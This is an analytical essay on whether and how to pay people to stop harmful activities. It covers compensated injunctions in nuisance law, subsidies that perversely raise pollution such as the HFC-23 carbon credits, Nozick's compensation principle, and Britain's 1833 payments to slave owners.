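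A wrong price can also make threats worthwhile. In Polinsky's factory example, the court sets damages at $4,000 a unit when the real harm is $7,000. The factory then makes a fourth unit, which earns $5,000 and does $7,000 of harm. It can also threaten to make a fifth unless the resident pays it not to. The fifth unit would cost each of them $3,000 after damages. If the factory carries out such threats until it is making seven units, the two sides together end up $32,000 worse off than at the efficient output. Under a complete injunction followed by failed negotiations, they would lose only $18,000. With smaller errors or better bargaining, damages could lead to the smaller loss, so Polinsky concluded that neither injunctions nor damages are better in general.

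Courts are also more likely to undervalue property than to overvalue it. They usually use its market price, which Krier and Schwab note tends to be too low, because an owner who values his property at less than the market does will probably have sold it. Under rule four, the court would undervalue the business, and the neighbours would sometimes close one that should stay open. Under the double reverse twist, the court would undervalue the neighbours' homes, and the payment would sometimes be too small to close a business that should close.

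Ayres and Goldbart studied rules that let either side veto the transfer. Applied here, such a rule would stop the activity only if the residents agreed to pay the official price and the actor agreed to accept it. If the business was worth $100,000, the harm was $80,000 and the price was $70,000, the actor would refuse and the business would continue. The veto would not help when the price is too high, because the residents would still refuse to pay. It would also remove the compulsion that distinguishes rule four from rule three.

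Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, defended official prices even when they are inaccurate. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $1,500, and the court charges the average, $1,000. An actor whose activity is worth $900 will stop. That is a mistake if the harm is really $500, but across the three possibilities stopping gains $100 on average. If bargaining is impossible, an injunction or a refusal of relief settles whether the activity continues without any comparison of its value with the average harm. Krier and Schwab asked how a judge would learn the three levels of harm and their probabilities, and what it would cost to find out. The average is only as accurate as those figures, and a court that knows only that the harm is "substantial" cannot calculate one.

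Under rule four, the uncertain figure is the actor's loss, which the actor knows better than anyone else. The actor therefore has a reason to forecast high profits and describe every cheaper remedy as impractical. The conflicting estimates of Spur's loss suggest that one company's accounts do not settle the amount. Smith (2004) listed the manipulation of official prices among his reasons for preferring property rules, which leave valuation to owners. An actor might also expand its business to raise the payment, or start one to be paid to stop it.

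An actor's loss may also be hard to value in money. Guan's *Property Rights and Involuntary Contracting* describes a 1929 Kansas case in which a railway wanted land for extra tracks. A chemical manufacturer used the land for a road to its plant and for pipes to soap factories a quarter of a mile away. If the railway had only paid cash, the manufacturer would have had to buy a new route from the one neighbour who could provide it, and that neighbour could have charged a huge price. The railway instead used its power of eminent domain to take a wider strip, gave the manufacturer a new route and covered various moving costs. A feedlot owner might similarly receive another site, so that the court would not have to guess what finding one would cost him. Guan does not recommend such terms in every case, because officials need time and money to design them.

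Other critics would leave more disputes to bargaining. Krier and Schwab suspected that if judges always step in when negotiations stall, people will never learn to negotiate well. Their example is a landowner who buys a plot he can reach only across his neighbour's land. If he knows a court will fix a price for access, he has little reason to arrange it before he buys. A developer like Webb would have a stronger reason to settle with the feedlot before building if no court would set the price afterwards. *Optional Law in Property*, a later defence of Calabresi and Melamed's approach, likewise prefers property rules where bargaining is easy, because these rules make better use of what each side privately knows. The argument about learning to negotiate is weaker against rule four where thousands of people suffer from one factory, since practice at negotiating will not remove the free riders.

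### Letting the state choose or pay

Krier and Schwab saw that the twist looks strange only in a courtroom, since governments already separate the person who chooses from the person who pays. When a government offers farmers money to leave cotton land unplanted, the farmers choose and the government pays. When it orders factories to clean their smoke and gives them a tax allowance for the equipment, it both chooses and pays. A homeowner must pay property tax, but a factory taxed on each unit of pollution can pay less by polluting less.

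The cotton payment works much like the double reverse twist. A government could offer the feedlot $100,000 to close and recover the money through a tax on the residents. The residents would not have to agree on anything, and none could refuse to contribute. The feedlot's owner would compare the offer with the value of his business, which he knows better than any official.

The government still has to estimate the harm, and it may pay much more than the actor loses. Officials who suspect the feedlot is worth only $50,000 could save money by offering $60,000. But if it is worth $80,000, the owner will refuse, and the residents will keep suffering $100,000 of harm that would have cost $80,000 to end. Officials who do not know what the business is worth have to choose between overpaying and missing some efficient closures.

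A legislature could instead use rule four itself, by ordering the closure, paying the feedlot its assessed loss and taxing the residents. This solves the paradox, but the legislature can no longer rely on anyone to compare the price with his own loss. To know whether closure is efficient, it must measure the residents' loss as well as the feedlot's. Calabresi and Melamed made a similar point about collective decisions in general, which require officials to measure the benefits of an activity as well as its costs.

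A vote is not a reliable substitute for that comparison. Krier and Schwab pointed out that if the residents of Sun City had voted on whether Webb should pay to remove the feedlot, the result would have been certain, because the voters would have paid nothing. A vote can also give the wrong result when the voters do pay. Suppose closure costs $50,000 and the government charges 1,000 households $50 each to cover it. If 600 households suffer $20 of harm each and 400 suffer $220 each, the total harm is $100,000 and closure is efficient. But the 600 households would lose $30 each from closure, and they would outvote the other 400.

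If the government taxed each household half of the harm it suffers, the 600 would pay $10 each and the 400 would pay $110 each. That would raise the same $50,000 and leave every household better off. But officials would have to value the harm to each household, and the main reason for pricing the actor's loss instead was to avoid doing that.

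## Does paying people to stop encourage others to start?

The examples so far began with an existing feedlot or factory, so the only question was whether it should stop. But a rule that pays actors to stop also matters to people deciding whether to open a feedlot, enlarge one or keep an old one going. If neighbours pay $50,000 to close one feedlot and somebody opens another beside them in the hope of the same payment, the neighbours have gained very little.

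### Taxes and payments in the long run

A government can encourage a polluter to cut back by taxing each tonne of pollution or by paying for each tonne avoided. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates argued that the two policies have the same effect on a firm already in business but different effects on the number of firms.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each tonne of smoke does $1,000 of harm. A typical factory emits 10 tonnes a year and could cut that to 6 by spending $2,000 on cleaner fuel. Under a tax of $1,000 a tonne, the cleaner fuel saves the owner $4,000 in tax. Under a payment of $1,000 for each tonne below 10, it earns him $4,000. He buys the fuel in either case, but the tax lowers his profits and the payment raises them.

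| Change in the factory's yearly profit | Tax | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner fuel | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Tax paid or payment received | −$6,000 | +$4,000 |
| **Total** | **−$8,000** | **+$2,000** |

The $8,000 is the factory's cost to society after it cuts back, made up of $2,000 in extra fuel and $6,000 in harm from the remaining smoke. A factory that cannot earn that much closes under the tax, as it should. The economist Spulber confirmed that charges on pollution lead to the right number of firms when each polluter is small.

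The payment makes the trade $2,000 a year more profitable than it was before the policy. Somebody who would have lost $1,000 a year running such a factory can now make $1,000, so he opens one. Each such newcomer costs society $9,000 a year in trading losses, fuel and smoke. If there were 100 factories at the start, the payment first cuts their smoke from 1,000 tonnes to 600. If 70 newcomers then open, the total rises to 1,020 tonnes, more than before the policy.

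The figure of seventy is illustrative, and in practice the extra output would lower prices and discourage some of the newcomers. The economist Kohn says only that the payment can leave emissions higher than they would have been without it. *Subsidies to Industry and the Environment* adds that, for subsidies in general, total emissions may fall if the subsidised industry draws its workers and materials from a dirtier one. People living beside the new factories would still be exposed to their emissions.

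The payment in this example is equivalent to the tax plus a cheque for $10,000, since the owner would pay $6,000 in tax and be left with $4,000. The tax makes him clean up, and the cheque draws in newcomers. If the government sent the cheque only to the owners of the original 100 factories, and let them keep it even if they closed, newcomers would face the tax alone. Existing owners would be no worse off than under the payment, and nobody could get the money by opening a factory.

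Rule four also offers newcomers no profit if the court sets the price correctly, because a factory that receives exactly what it loses by stopping ends up no richer than if it had carried on. Krier and Schwab's double reverse twist is more likely to encourage newcomers, because it bases the payment on the harm to the residents. In their example, the residents must pay a business worth $50,000 a total of $100,000 if it closes. Anyone who could build a similar feedlot nearby for $60,000 would make $40,000 by closing it. A court could refuse to pay such a newcomer, since Krier and Schwab meant the payment for a business that had done nothing wrong, but it would have to work out why the newcomer had come.

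### Investing in something that may have to close

Rule four has a different weakness, because a business that expects full compensation can ignore the chance that it will have to stop. Suppose a feedlot owner is considering building sheds that cost $70,000 and will bring in $100,000 if the feedlot stays open, but there is an even chance that a growing town will make it close. The sheds are worth $50,000 on average, so he should not build them. If a court would award him the full $100,000 on closure, he gets $100,000 either way and builds them.

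Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro proved a general version of this in 1984 for land that a government may take. Full compensation leads owners to invest too much in the land. Paying nothing, or a sum that does not depend on what they build, gives them the right incentive. If the feedlot owner would receive $40,000 with or without the sheds, adding them before a closure would not increase his payment.

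Paying the owner nothing, or too little, can lead residents to close a feedlot that is worth more than the harm it causes. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro recognised that officials who look only at their own budget may treat land they do not pay for as free, and residents using rule four might do the same. If residents could close the feedlot for $40,000 after the owner had built the sheds, they would do it to avoid $60,000 of harm, although the sheds alone were worth $100,000. A single price cannot easily make the owner cautious about building and the residents cautious about closing. A court could charge the residents the full loss, pay the owner the fixed sum and send the difference to the treasury, but residents would resent paying $100,000 when the owner receives only part of it.

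In 1986, Louis Kaplow extended the argument to all legal changes, treating compensation for a new law as a form of insurance. A company investing in a product that may prove dangerous should account for the risk of a ban, just as it accounts for the risk that a rival will invent something better. Governments do not compensate it for losses to a rival, and if they always compensated it for a ban, it would invest as if no ban could happen. Owners worried about the risk can invest in several businesses or seek private insurance, and insurers have a reason to charge more for riskier plants.

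This argument is strongest when the owner could have foreseen the ban. A promise of compensation would hardly have changed what Spur's predecessors built in 1956. But Spur later added 79 acres, and covering their cost relieved it of a risk it could have avoided by not expanding.

### Carbon credits for HFC-23

The best-documented case of payments changing what polluters do comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Industrialised countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project had kept out of the air.

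Some of the most profitable projects were at factories making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. These factories also produce HFC-23, an unwanted gas that the scheme counted as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide. UNFCCC, the UN climate body, put the cost of destroying it at under $0.50 for the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. A factory that produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of refrigerant could earn 351 credits for each tonne of refrigerant. At $10 a credit, that was $3,510, while destroying the gas cost at most $176. The refrigerant itself sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan (about $1,150) a tonne in 2008.

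The scheme's designers had tried to prevent abuse. Only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 qualified. A factory could earn credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its best year of that period. The proportion of HFC-23 that counted, the waste rate, could not exceed 3 per cent or the factory's own lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was less. By mid-2010, 22 such projects had received 52 per cent of all credits issued, according to *Note on AM0001* by the CDM Meth Panel, the UN panel that reviewed the scheme's methods.

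In *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch asked the UN to tighten these rules, using records from 19 projects and 163 of their monitoring reports. Before the scheme, waste rates ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent. Under it, eleven factories kept theirs at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. Another factory began below its limit and exceeded it in every later report.

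The strongest evidence comes from two factories that reached their yearly output limit early, so they could earn no credits for a whole reporting period. Both produced much less waste in those months, and one cut its waste rate to 1.1 per cent. Output also followed the credits. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, shut down in April 2008 and started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. The Meth Panel counted twelve factories that stopped at the limit, six that went past it and two that never reached it.

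Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, evaluated the HFC-23 projects and proposed a much stricter limit on the waste that could earn credits. We can't tell from the records what the factories would have done without the scheme. The Meth Panel pointed out that the waste rate also depends on how hard a factory is running and the age of its catalyst, and that owners have some reason to keep waste low because it uses up fluorine. But the factory whose waste rate fell to 1.1 per cent was making a normal amount of refrigerant then, so a change in output is unlikely to explain the drop.

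It is less clear how much the scheme added to the world's emissions. The panel noted that subsidised factories may have taken sales from newer ones that wasted less, in which case not all the refrigerant the subsidised factories made was extra. Some factories also destroyed more HFC-23 than they could claim credit for, and at least part of that excess would otherwise have escaped, which would offset some of the undeserved credits.

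Russia provides a comparison with factories that had no such limits. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, described research by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss on four Russian factories in Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for industrialised countries that let host governments approve credits themselves. Three of the factories dropped their safeguards, and the fourth had never had any. At one of them, the waste rate of another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from about 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent. The operators of three factories removed the limits in 2011 and then raised their waste gases to unprecedented levels, according to Davis (2015), in *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*. The factories destroyed the extra gas, so the damage came from the countries that bought the credits,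 which could then emit more themselves.

The European Union, the largest buyer of the credits, banned their use in its carbon market from 1 January 2013, along with credits for nitrous oxide from making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011*, 2011). Companies could still use credits earned before 2013 to cover their 2012 emissions until the end of April 2013. *EU moves to ban fake carbon credits*, from the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, blamed that extra time on lobbying by a few large companies.

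The Commission argued that the high returns encouraged factories to make as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed. Governments had agreed to phase out the refrigerant for most uses under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and EU countries were helping to pay for that. European companies' payments to the factories therefore rewarded production that their governments were paying to end. The Commission also said that adipic acid production had moved from Europe to factories abroad that earned credits. This is a version of the newcomer problem, in which production moves to where payment is available.

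### Threats to carry on

Shortly before the ban took effect, the factories' right to release the gas became a bargaining point. In 2011 Xie Fei, an official at the Chinese fund that managed part of the credit revenue, said of the producers, "If there's no trading of credits, they'll stop incinerating the gases." EIA's *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions* called this blackmail and a demand for a climate ransom. In *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas*, Xie told the journalist Meng that he was reporting the companies' views, not making a threat. He asked why a company would destroy the gas with no buyer for the credits and no legal duty to destroy it.

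This was reasonable as a prediction. After their credit projects ended in 2013, Indian factories were free to release HFC-23 until October 2016. Aircraft measurements in the summer of 2016 suggested that many were doing so, according to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020).

The price made the Chinese position look like extortion. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Meng that China's 256 million HFC-23 credits were worth more than €1.6 billion even at that month's record low, and that destroying the gas they represented would cost about €43.5 million. The companies' loss from stopping was therefore about a thirty-seventh of the credits' value. Under rule four, a public body would have paid them close to €43.5 million, but because the scheme was voluntary and priced the gas by the harm it would do, they could earn the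 €1.6 billion.

Krier and Schwab would object to the word extortion. In their example, a polluter does $100,000 of harm to a resident and would have to spend $1,000,000 to stop. If the resident wins an injunction, he can threaten to enforce it unless the polluter pays him almost $1,000,000. Courts avoid this by awarding him $100,000 in damages instead, which leaves the polluter with all of the $900,000 that the two could have shared. Krier and Schwab see no reason to call this gain unjust only when the resident takes it, since neither side was entitled to it.

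The same reasoning applies to the coal-burning company, which can press for most of the $50,000 surplus under rule three but gets none of it under rule four. Who gets the surplus doesn't affect efficiency, as long as the deal goes through. So the case for limiting the company's compensation to its loss has to rest on something else, such as the risk that haggling will prevent a deal or the view that nobody should profit from endangering other people.

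The objection is weaker when the actor creates the danger to sell relief from it. If a man with no use for a factory lights a smoky fire upwind of the town and asks for $50,000 to put it out, the payment would only restore the clean air the householders had before, and there is a gain to divide only because he lit the fire. Rule four handles this case well in principle, because putting out the fire costs him nothing, so the assessed price is zero. The court does not have to investigate his motives, but it does have to detect any false claim that the fire was part of a profitable business.

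The limit works less well if the court repays what he spent. Suppose he builds a real but unprofitable feedlot for $60,000 and the court awards him the full cost when it closes. He makes no profit but has risked nothing, and he may come out ahead if the residents offer him more to avoid a court case. To discourage him, the court would have to award what the feedlot was worth to him as a going business, which is very little.

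### Which safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is a cut-off date, after which newcomers cannot qualify for payment. The HFC-23 scheme had one, and it kept new factories from earning credits. But a factory that qualified was paid every year according to how much product it made and how much waste it generated, so it still had a reason to increase both. The date also gave owners a reason to keep old factories running, because they would lose the credits if they built newer, less wasteful ones to replace them. A cut-off needs to fix the amount of the payment as well as who can receive it.

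The baseline date also needs to be in the past. In 2007, governments agreed to measure developing countries' cuts in HCFCs, the family of chemicals that includes HCFC-22, from their average output in 2009 and 2010. A country that made more in those two years would start its cuts from a higher level. Similarly, a town that announces it will buy out every feedlot open next January should expect some new ones to open before then.

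Reformers of the HFC-23 scheme tried to reduce the payment instead. Carbon Market Watch proposed giving credit for a waste rate of no more than 0.2 per cent, whatever the factory's actual rate. That would cut the credits per tonne of refrigerant from 351 to about 23. At $10 each, they would still more than cover the running cost of destroying the gas, but they would no longer be worth more than the refrigerant. CDM Watch (2011) argued that the scheme should also limit credits to a factory's average past output instead of its highest. Both changes would have based the payment less on the harm avoided and more on the actor's cost, as rule four does.

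Refusing to pay anyone who started with notice of the danger follows the same logic as coming to the nuisance, with the actor as the late arrival, but the refusal is hard to keep to. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider's article of the same name, modelled the carbon scheme as a two-step game. A developer decides whether to build a polluting plant that is worth building only if it earns credits, and the scheme's board then decides whether to issue them. The board would prefer that nobody built the plant, and may announce in advance that it will refuse. Once the plant exists, though, the pollution will escape if the board refuses, whereas the plant will destroy most of it if the board pays. The board therefore pays, and the developer builds the plant because it expects this.

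Calel thought that repeating the game would not help, because developers do best by always building and the board's best response is always to pay. That seems too pessimistic if each plant has a different developer, as Calel expected, because a newcomer who has watched the board turn away several others would expect to lose money by building. The board did keep refusing credits to new HCFC-22 factories, but this left some of them releasing HFC-23. China had seven or eight such factories outside the scheme, according to EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*. A payer can refuse newcomers without allowing this harm only if it can also make them stop.

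Paying only for past investment, like the fixed sum that Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro recommended, has the attraction that later investment doesn't raise the payment. The payer covers what the owner invested before a given date, less wear, and nothing he added afterwards. In Spur's case, that could have meant paying for the original 35 acres and leaving the company to bear the loss on the rest. If the business had become very profitable, the owner may still lose more than he receives. The payment can then be too low to show whether closure is worth its full cost, and somebody else has to make that comparison.

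A single payment combined with a ban avoids most of the trouble that yearly payments caused. In 2013 the fund that helps developing countries carry out the Montreal Protocol agreed to give China up to $385 million to end its HCFC production by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). The agreement also covered idle factory capacity, which its owners lost little by giving up but could otherwise have brought into use as other factories closed. Unlike the carbon credits, this money came with an obligation to stop, so producers could not keep earning it by making more refrigerant.

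For HFC-23, China replaced payments with a legal duty. From 15 September 2021 it banned factories from releasing the gas directly, and IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, reports that they must halt production if their equipment for destroying or storing the gas breaks down. Under this rule, a newcomer must pay for destruction, much as under the tax, and gets nothing for stopping.

The ban still depends on knowing whether factories comply. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, a study of air measurements, estimated that the world released 14,000 tonnes in 2023. That was less than the peak of 17,300 in 2019 but five times what countries reported for 2021. China reported 1,100 tonnes for 2021, while a scientific panel's report for the UN Environment Programme estimated that eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023. Such measurements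 cannot show which factories released the gas, and those that did saved the cost of destroying it.

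## Is it fair to pay someone to stop endangering others?

For years, buyers of carbon credits paid Chinese factories to destroy the greenhouse gas HFC-23. In 2021 the government ordered the factories to stop releasing the gas and to cover the cost themselves. An owner could call the order unfair because he had planned around the income, and a neighbour could answer that nobody should have paid him at all. Efficiency cannot settle that argument, because closing a business that does more harm than it is worth is efficient whether its owner receives its full value or nothing.

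People who disagree about such payments may differ over whether anyone owes the actor money, who should provide it, or how much it should be. The Arizona court thought Spur deserved payment, but it required the developer, not the residents, to pay. Someone else might be willing to pay for Spur's move but not its lost profits.

### The case for paying

An actor with a plausible claim to compensation has usually broken no law. People can avoid a fine by obeying the rules, but a new ban on feedlots near towns also burdens owners who obeyed every existing rule.

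Someone ordered to stop has a stronger claim to compensation if he relied on something the authorities told him. Lawyers speak of "legitimate expectations", meaning expectations that a public body has created and should not lightly disappoint. Suppose a county gives a farmer a 20-year permit for cattle pens, he borrows $500,000 to build them, and the county changes its mind in the third year. He cannot recover the money, which he spent because of the permit. His claim would be much weaker if he had built the pens merely because no rule forbade them. Every business relies on existing law in that way, and a legislature that had to compensate them all could hardly change anything.

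Whether the dangerous activity was there first matters partly because it affects what the neighbours paid for their homes. A family that buys a house beside a working feedlot pays less because of the smell. If the family then has the feedlot closed without compensating the owner, it gets a house free of the smell at a discounted price. Making the family contribute to the owner's costs takes back some of that windfall. But this reasoning does not apply to people who lived there before the feedlot came, or to children born beside it. It also does not apply to a danger that nobody knew about at the time of sale, since the price would not have reflected it.

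Another argument for payment is that the public, rather than one party alone, should carry a burden created in the general interest. France's highest administrative court applied this principle in 1938, when it held that the state must compensate La Fleurette, a company that had to stop making imitation cream under a 1934 law protecting the dairy trade. The judges noted that nobody had alleged any danger to health, so the case is a poor guide to hazardous activities. La Fleurette lost its trade so that dairy farmers could gain, whereas a smoky factory is already burdening its neighbours when they ask it to stop.

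The burden of a ban may also fall on people other than the actor. In the coal example, an ordinary injunction would give the rich householders clean air at the expense of the factory's poor workers and customers. Calabresi and Melamed thought this would be "disastrous" for a society that wants more equality.

This argument depends on who is rich, and it reverses if the factory's owners are rich and the neighbours poor. Calabresi and Melamed noted that a society could then choose to set the factory's compensation below its real loss, although they saw obvious disadvantages in adjusting awards for this reason. Even in their own example, payment protects the workers only because the factory stays open and burns better coal; if it had to close, the compensation would go to its owners.

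### Nozick's principle of compensation

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a more general argument for payment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defended a state that does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. Because he believed that individuals have strong rights against force, he had to explain what could justify forbidding someone to do something that might never hurt anybody.

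Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy. A seizure at the wheel could kill someone, but a particular person with epilepsy might drive all his life without an accident, so forbidding him to drive may prevent no harm. In a society that depends on cars, he then has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick thought the people made safer by the ban should compensate him for this.

Robert Nozick did not think that everyone who is stopped from endangering others must be compensated. In his view, if a man wants to play Russian roulette with his gun pointed at you, you may stop him without paying for his lost amusement. Nor must the people living near a factory compensate its owner for giving up an efficient but very dangerous process.

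Nozick first tried to explain the difference by saying that driving is an important activity that almost everybody does, while roulette and the dangerous process are not. But almost any act can be described as ordinary. The roulette player is having fun, and the manufacturer is earning a living. Nozick therefore considered what position the ban leaves the person in, rather than the type of activity. The ban on driving leaves the epileptic worse off than people normally are. The manufacturer loses his most profitable process, but he still has other profitable ones, like everybody else whose best option happens to be safe. If the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living, he might have a claim.

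Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding actions that only might harm others must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. If the compensation would exceed what the extra safety is worth to them, they will be unwilling or unable to pay, and the ban will not happen. Rule four works the same way but usually requires a larger payment, because it covers the actor's whole loss. A firm that switches to a safer process at a cost of $100,000 a year and still makes a profit would receive $100,000 under rule four and nothing under Nozick's principle. The principle therefore offers more to drivers, and to people who would lose their only livelihood, than to the companies that usually appear in nuisance cases.

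### Paying only for relief

Nozick generally thought that people should get what they want from others by agreement, so he had to explain why other road users need not bargain with the epileptic. Buying bread leaves you better off than if the baker had never existed, but paying a man not to harm you only gets you back to where you would have been without him. Nozick called the second kind of exchange unproductive, provided that the seller's only reason to do the harmful thing is to sell you relief from it.

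He illustrated the proviso with a neighbour who plans an ugly building on his own land. If the neighbour really wants the building, you have to pay him whatever price you both agree on to stop it, even though you would be happier if he did not exist. If he drew up the plan only so that you would pay him to drop it, the exchange is unproductive, because if everybody knew such deals were impossible, he would have no reason to draw up the plan and you would be no worse off.

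A blackmailer is in the same position as the second neighbour. Nozick thought that a seller of silence could fairly charge only what he gives up by keeping silent. Suppose publishing a secret would raise an author's royalties from $22,000 to $30,000. She may charge at most $8,000 to leave it out, even if its subject would pay $50,000. Like the assessed price under rule four, this covers the seller's loss and gives her no share of the buyer's gain. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, writes that an unproductive exchange seems merely to transfer money, which gives at least some reason to ban it.

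Handfield's *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* sets out what this implies for bans. If a deal to stop the activity would have been productive, those who ban it owe the price the two sides would have reached by bargaining. If the other person wanted only to be paid to abstain, they owe him nothing. The epileptic is an intermediate case. Other people gain only relief from the risk of his driving, but he wants to drive for his own reasons, so they owe him compensation for his disadvantage and no more.

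This gives a reason, which Krier and Schwab thought was missing in such cases, for limiting what the HFC-23 factories could earn. The credits were worth about 37 times what it cost to destroy the gas, and the buyers gained only relief from a gas that the factories produced. On Nozick's view, the most the owners could fairly ask was the cost of destroying it. Krier and Schwab could reply that this assumes the factories had no right to release the gas. The objection has some force, because Nozick lets the neighbour who sincerely wants his ugly building bargain for as much as he can get, even though he too sells only relief, on the ground that the building would violate nobody's rights.

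### Objections to Nozick

Nozick argued that you may have a right to forbid something only on condition that you pay. He was answering his own objection that either you have a right to forbid an epileptic to drive and owe him nothing, or you have no such right and should leave him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his answer, in legal terms, as protecting the risk-taker's claim with a liability rule.

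Other defenders of natural rights thought this conceded too much. Randy Barnett, a libertarian critic, argued in 1977 that a right can be set aside only with its holder's consent, so compensation can never justify violating one. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, agrees that Nozick abandoned the strict view of rights he started from. Warren would let people use force against someone who has begun an attack, such as an armed robber entering a house, but not against someone who merely makes an attack more likely, such as a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. He admits that his approach does not obviously justify banning drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, the cases a theory of risk most needs to cover.

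Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted no state at all, feared that if risky activities could be banned with compensation, there would be no limit to the bans. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he asked why a government should not ban alcohol, which makes crime and road accidents more likely, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. Nozick means to prevent this by requiring those who impose a ban to compensate the people it restricts. But this restrains them only if the compensation is substantial, and his principle covers less than the whole loss, so a drinker who can still enjoy himself in other ways might get no more than the juice.

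How much the principle protects people therefore depends on what counts as a disadvantage, and Nozick conceded that he had no theory of it. Handfield infers that he must have had an objective standard in mind. On that reading, an epileptic who loves driving would be compensated for taxi fares but not for the lost pleasure. An objective standard is easier for officials to apply, but it leaves people with unusual tastes worse off than before the ban.

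Another difficulty is that Nozick words his principle to cover actions that "might harm others", whether or not they might violate anyone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes point out that this lets Nozick allow a ban on blackmail as long as the blackmailer receives compensation. The principle would also cover a shop that takes customers from a rival, which harms the rival but violates no right.

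### The claim not to be endangered

The argument against payment is that if people have a claim not to be endangered, an actor who stops endangering them gives up nothing that was his. Few people think that pedestrians should pay for a drunk driver's taxi home. He may be no more dangerous than a driver with epilepsy, but unlike that driver, he chose to be dangerous.

In environmental policy, this view is usually called the polluter pays principle. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted it in 1972. Polluters were to bear the cost of the controls public authorities required, and governments were generally not to subsidise them, partly because subsidies would distort trade. Under the OECD's version, the coal company would have to buy the better coal itself, but it would not have to pay for smoke its neighbours had already breathed.

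Nozick took a similar view of pollution that damages property, as opposed to activities that only risk harm. He thought society should permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, and that the fairest arrangement makes those who benefit pay those who suffer. Airlines or airports, for instance, might soundproof the houses under a flight path and pay for any remaining fall in their value. They would eventually pass the cost on to passengers. If passengers would not pay enough to cover it, the noisier flights should not continue.

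The arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt the actor's claim. In the coal example, the company would lose $100,000 by stopping because cheap coal saves it that much, but the smoke does $150,000 of damage to its neighbours. If the company had to pay for that damage, burning cheap coal would leave it $50,000 worse off, so it would lose nothing by stopping. The same is true whenever stopping is efficient, because the harm is then larger than the actor's loss. A compensated injunction that works as intended therefore always repays the actor for a gain it had only because it did not pay for the harm.

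This argument assumes that the company should pay for the harm. Coase would answer that smoke harms people only when a chimney and houses are close together. If the chimney had smoked over empty fields until a developer built beside it, we could equally say that the householders were trying to charge the factory for their own choice of site. The arithmetic is a good reply to an actor who arrived last or made the danger much worse, but it does not by itself show that the first to arrive was in the wrong.

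Defenders of a right not to be endangered must also say how much danger violates it, and Nozick thought no theory of natural rights had done so. One test would count a risk as a violation when its expected harm, its probability multiplied by its size, reaches some threshold. Anyone who believes that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights might set the threshold at a penny. That would forbid a great deal of ordinary life, because even a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 of damage would reach it.

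According to Nozick, the legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks. Each gains the freedom to drive and accepts that others will drive near him. Nozick objected that children who die in accidents never receive the benefits of this bargain. But the idea helps identify who needs to justify himself. Most drivers bear about as much risk as they create, whereas a feedlot with 30,000 cattle sends flies and smells to its neighbours and gets nothing comparable back. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, criticised Nozick for treating each risky act as something one person does to another, when everybody both bears and creates risk. He preferred public rules for the whole community, probably chosen democratically. Under such rules, an owner who had to stop would have much less to complain about if the same limits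 applied to everyone.

An actor who could not have known of the danger may not be to blame for the harm already done, but that does not give him a right to continue once he finds out. He may deserve to be spared damages for past harm and still have to bear the cost of stopping. Disputes over whether to pay or punish him tend to overlook this middle position.

### Britain's payment to slave owners

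The owners of enslaved people in the British West Indies could make every argument for payment given so far. Parliament had long permitted slavery in the colonies, the owners had bought land and people relying on the law, and the nation as a whole had decided to end the practice. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 gave the owners £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The sum was 40 per cent of government spending that year, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024).

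Researchers at University College London have documented awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to the project's submission to REF, the UK's assessment of university research. The awards averaged about £435. Officials recorded the claimants' names and the sums in registers, one of which appears in The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*.

According to History of Parliament, the money paid to British slave owners at abolition was to make up for the "confiscation" of their property. But if nobody can rightly own another person, abolition confiscated nothing and only stopped the owners from keeping what they had taken. The owners had acted lawfully and relied on the rules, but that does not show that they deserved compensation. Legal permission to harm people can support a claim against the government that gave it, but not against the victims. If the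 government owed the owners something for changing the rules, it owed far more to the people those rules had let them enslave.

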